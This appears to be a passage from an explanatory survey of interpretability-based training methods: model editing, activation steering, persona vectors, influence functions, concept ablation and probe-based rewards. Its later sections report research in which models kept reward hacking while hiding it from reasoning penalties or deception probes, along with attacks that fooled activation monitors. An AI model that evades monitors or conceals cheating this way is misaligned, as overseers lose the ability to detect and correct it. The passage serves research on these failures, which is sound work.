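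These comparisons had also put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, point out that editing researchers trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it and then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Ordinary training goes through all the examples repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues did the same, the success rate of one form of fine-tuning rose from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent on 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. Their final version, which also uses small groups of examples and trains only a chosen part of the network, beat the best specialised editors by an average of 33.72 per cent in their own tests. They chose the part by trying many, and found that nearly any part of any layer could learn the new facts.

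A single edit can also wreck a model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that an attempt to use ROME to make a model place China in Antarctica raised the model's perplexity 50-fold. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the loss rose by about 3.9. Such collapses are a known problem when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. Damage also accumulates over many edits. *Moir* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which repeated edits with MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts, reduced mathematical problem-solving to zero.

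In the preprint *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability…*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. Three of the edited models did no better than guessing on MMLU, although the usual test of the edits still showed complete success. A cautious form of fine-tuning also did damage, though it left the MMLU score unchanged. The model became worse at judging documents, and its accuracy fell from 59.2 to 47.1 per cent on a deliberately hard test that presented a correct, an outdated and a misleading document together.

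For facts that change often, it may be better not to change the network's weights. *MedKIT* (2026) compared ways of adding medical knowledge and found that editing the weights caused strong spillover and a broad loss of ability, while further training caused milder shifts. Retrieving text from a separate collection had almost no side effects.

### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs. To steer a model towards a concept, researchers can average its activations on texts that contain the concept, subtract the average on texts that don't, and add the resulting direction v to the activations a:

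steered a = a + αv

The number α sets the strength. If it is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model stops following instructions or writes nonsense.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two small Gemma 2 models. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and any zero makes the final score zero, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero. The table also shows how well some of the methods detected the concept in text, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

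| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, probably because the rest of the network hardly uses the direction the probe reads. Wu and colleagues also trained a direction for both purposes, and it scored 0.543 on steering, still well below prompting.

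The trained methods had 144 examples per concept, while the sparse autoencoder's features came with labels written by a language model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels were often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) blame the labels for much of the poor result. They matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, though prompting was still better.

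The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, because the LoRA score was measured on different concepts, and prompting also did better with the new, simpler labels. The gain also came from a large collection of labelled posts, so making the autoencoder useful for steering took more data. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

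### Choosing examples by what they would teach

Steering directions can also help choose training data. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, computed directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They had a model answer the same questions with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to avoid it, then subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first. When they later fine-tuned models on various datasets, the shift in activations along a trait's direction correlated with how strongly the trait appeared, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

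Researchers can also use the same directions to flag a harmful example before training. For each example, they measured how far the activations for the training answer lay along the trait's direction, then subtracted the same measurement for the answer the model would have given on its own. If the two are 3.0 and 0.5, the example pulls the model towards the trait by 2.5. They subtracted the second measurement because some questions, such as a request for a villain's speech, produce a high measurement whatever the answer.

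They applied this method to a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Training on the 500 highest-scoring examples strengthened the trait more than training on random ones. This generally held even after another language model had removed the examples in which it could recognise the trait. The method can therefore find examples that look harmless to a reader, which matters because a narrow dataset can have broad effects, as in emergent misalignment. However, it requires someone to name the trait in advance.

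Influence functions start from a particular output and look for the training examples responsible for it. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought this older statistical method to neural networks in 2017. The most direct approach would be to retrain the network without each example in turn, which is far too expensive. An influence function estimates the result from slopes:

change in weights when one example is removed ≈ H⁻¹ × (slope of the loss on that example) / n

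Here n is the number of examples, and H describes how the slopes of the average loss change with the weights. Multiplying the result by the slope of the loss on the output in question shows how much removing the example would affect that output.

Suppose a network has one weight w, always outputs w, and is trained on the targets 2, 2, 2 and 6. With a loss of ½(w − y)² for each target y, training settles at the average, 3, and H is 1. The slope for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it would lower w by 0.75. Removing it actually lowers w by 1, to 2, the average of the other three targets. In this network, the estimate gets closer to the true change as the number of examples grows.

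In large networks the method is much less exact. The number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights, which is about 16 million for ALVINN and far too many to store for a language model. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion weights. For small models, the most influential texts often only shared words with the output, while for the largest they were more often related to it in theme. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that such estimates can differ considerably from the result of retraining without the example, so they are better suited to choosing which examples to check.

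Koh and Liang used influence functions to find wrong labels in the training data of a spam filter. They deliberately mislabelled 10 per cent of the training emails and then simulated a person who checks a limited number of labels. Checking the most influential emails first restored accuracy faster than checking at random or starting with those with the highest loss. Influence functions use the inside of a network, but nobody has to understand what any weight does.

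Goodfire is trying to add an interpretation. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, the researchers compute:

effect on feature i = average over tokens of fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the activations. The result indicates how training on this text would affect the feature. The list included features for mathematics, pirate talk, and encouraging language, the last of which nobody had meant to teach.

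In June 2026 Goodfire published *Predictive Data Debugging*, by Bergen and colleagues, which aims to predict what a network will learn from a dataset before anyone trains on it. The forecast will miss any side effect for which its dictionary has no feature, and earlier dictionaries had large gaps. The forecast also has to beat training briefly on a sample of the data and testing the result, which is simpler.

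Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri provide more direct evidence in their work on tracing behaviour to data, which Goodfire also published in 2026. They found that a version of OLMo 2, an open language model, would comply with some dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. They compared the change in activations behind this behaviour with the differences between preferred and rejected answers in the training data, and ranked the examples by similarity. Retraining without the top-ranked examples reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent, and swapping their preferred and rejected answers reduced it by 78 per cent. They report that the method outperformed both gradient-based methods related to influence functions and a language model asked to judge the examples, at less than a tenth of the cost. This is a strong test because they retrained the model, but it covers only one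 model and the researchers are associated with Goodfire.

### Learning something else from the same data

A network may learn both something useful and something harmful from the same example, so removing bad examples is not always possible. Some methods instead leave the data unchanged and alter what the network learns from it.

Chen and colleagues tried to limit unwanted traits by adding a trait's direction to the activations during training. Suppose the training answers require a reading of 1 along the "sycophancy" direction and the model produces 0. Gradient descent would normally change the weights to close the gap. If the researchers add 1 themselves, the gap is already closed, so this part of the loss doesn't change the weights. After training they stop adding the direction, and the reading falls back to 0. In their experiments, this limited the growth of unwanted traits and did less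 harm to general ability than subtracting the direction from the finished model.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a direction during training instead. If v has length 1, the later layers receive:

a′ = a − (a·v)v

For example, with a = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), a′ is (0, 4). A weight change that affected only the first number of a would not change the output, so gradient descent does not push the weights toward it. The researchers choose which directions to remove by looking at the texts that activate each direction most. They stop removing the directions once training is over.

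When tested on the flawed code that causes emergent misalignment, the method reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions about tenfold without any change to the data, and the model still learned to write the flawed code. With ordinary fine-tuning, an engineer would have had to guess which kinds of question the training would affect and then add examples of good behaviour.

It is less clear how long such a block lasts. Goodfire warns that removing a fixed direction from the slopes eventually fails if the data keep rewarding the concept, because the network learns another way to represent it. Casademunt and colleagues removed the direction from the activations instead, but they fine-tuned only briefly. With longer fine-tuning, the network might learn a way around the block.

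In *Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire trained probes to recognise from Gemma 3 12B's internal activity when it was making up a claim. They then used the probes' readings in reinforcement learning to reward the model for correcting or withdrawing such claims. Goodfire reports that the trained model, running together with the probes, was 58 per cent less likely to hallucinate than the original and did about as well on standard tests. Because the probes also helped during use, the figure doesn't show how much the training alone achieved. Goodfire was evaluating its own method, and independent researchers do not yet seem to have replicated the result.

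The probes still need labelled examples, but once trained they can score any number of new answers that a person or another model would otherwise have to check one by one.

### Can training defeat the signal?

Many safety researchers object to any use of internal readings in training. If developers reward a model for a low reading on a lie detector, it may learn to lie in a way the detector misses, and developers could then no longer rely on the detector.

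Training a model to lower a probe's reading could hide invented claims from the probe without stopping the model from writing them. Suppose the probe uses the first of two activations to detect an invented claim, while the later layers use the sum of both. At first, an invented claim produces (1, 0). If gradient descent can adjust the weights to lower the probe's reading, it can make the same claim produce (0, 1). The probe then reads 0, but the sum is still 1, so the model still writes the claim.

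In 2024 Bailey and colleagues showed that such evasion is possible in large models. They searched for inputs that made a model comply with harmful requests while its activations looked harmless to a monitor. Their attacks often reduced the share of harmful answers the monitor caught from 100 per cent to zero, while 90 per cent of the attempts to get a harmful answer still succeeded. Because the attacks were deliberate, they don't show that ordinary training leads to such evasion.

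OpenAI found a similar effect in 2025 when it penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but mentioned it less. The penalty was based on the model's written reasoning, which a model can change more directly than its activations.

To address this, Goodfire feeds the text written by the model in training to a frozen copy of the original model and runs the probe on the copy's activations. Because the copy's weights never change, moving the signal from (1, 0) to (0, 1) inside the model in training can change the reward only if it changes the text. According to Goodfire, the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

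The frozen copy closes one loophole but leaves others open. The model might learn to write invented claims in a style that the probe wasn't trained on, or avoid mistakes by giving vague answers. The first kind of failure appeared in a 2026 experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by writing the expected answers into the code, and penalised them when a probe detected deception. Some models kept cheating but added justifications that got past the probe. In others, the activations drifted until the probe stopped working, even without a penalty.

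The models became honest when the penalty was strong and training kept them close to their original behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the penalty itself should not teach a model to hide its activations in this kind of reinforcement learning. The penalty acts through the model's choice of text, and no gradient passes back through the probe. The objection is therefore strongest against training directly through a probe, and weaker against using a probe only to score finished answers. In either case, developers need evidence independent of the probe that the behaviour has changed.

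A related worry is that developers who train with interpretability tools can no longer use them as an independent check. Goodfire suggests keeping some techniques for training and others for testing, which works only if the techniques fail in different ways. For example, two linear probes trained on the same examples would probably miss the same lies.

### How much data do these methods save?

Most of these methods need some examples. Editing, steering and probes need much less data than a normal training run, but prompting needs none and outperformed steering in the tests of steering.

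Concept ablation fine-tuning is the clearest case here of an improvement with no change to the data. Influence functions, persona vectors used as filters, and the work on OLMo 2 instead help developers choose their data better, by removing, correcting or inspecting examples. This can leave a developer with less data than before.

These results all concern particular facts, concepts or faults. None of the studies used knowledge of a language model's internals to lower its loss on ordinary text by nearly as much as more data or computation can. For faults that an engineer can describe, prompting or well-run fine-tuning is still the strongest baseline. Internal methods have worked best on unintended effects of training, where it is hard to know which examples to add.
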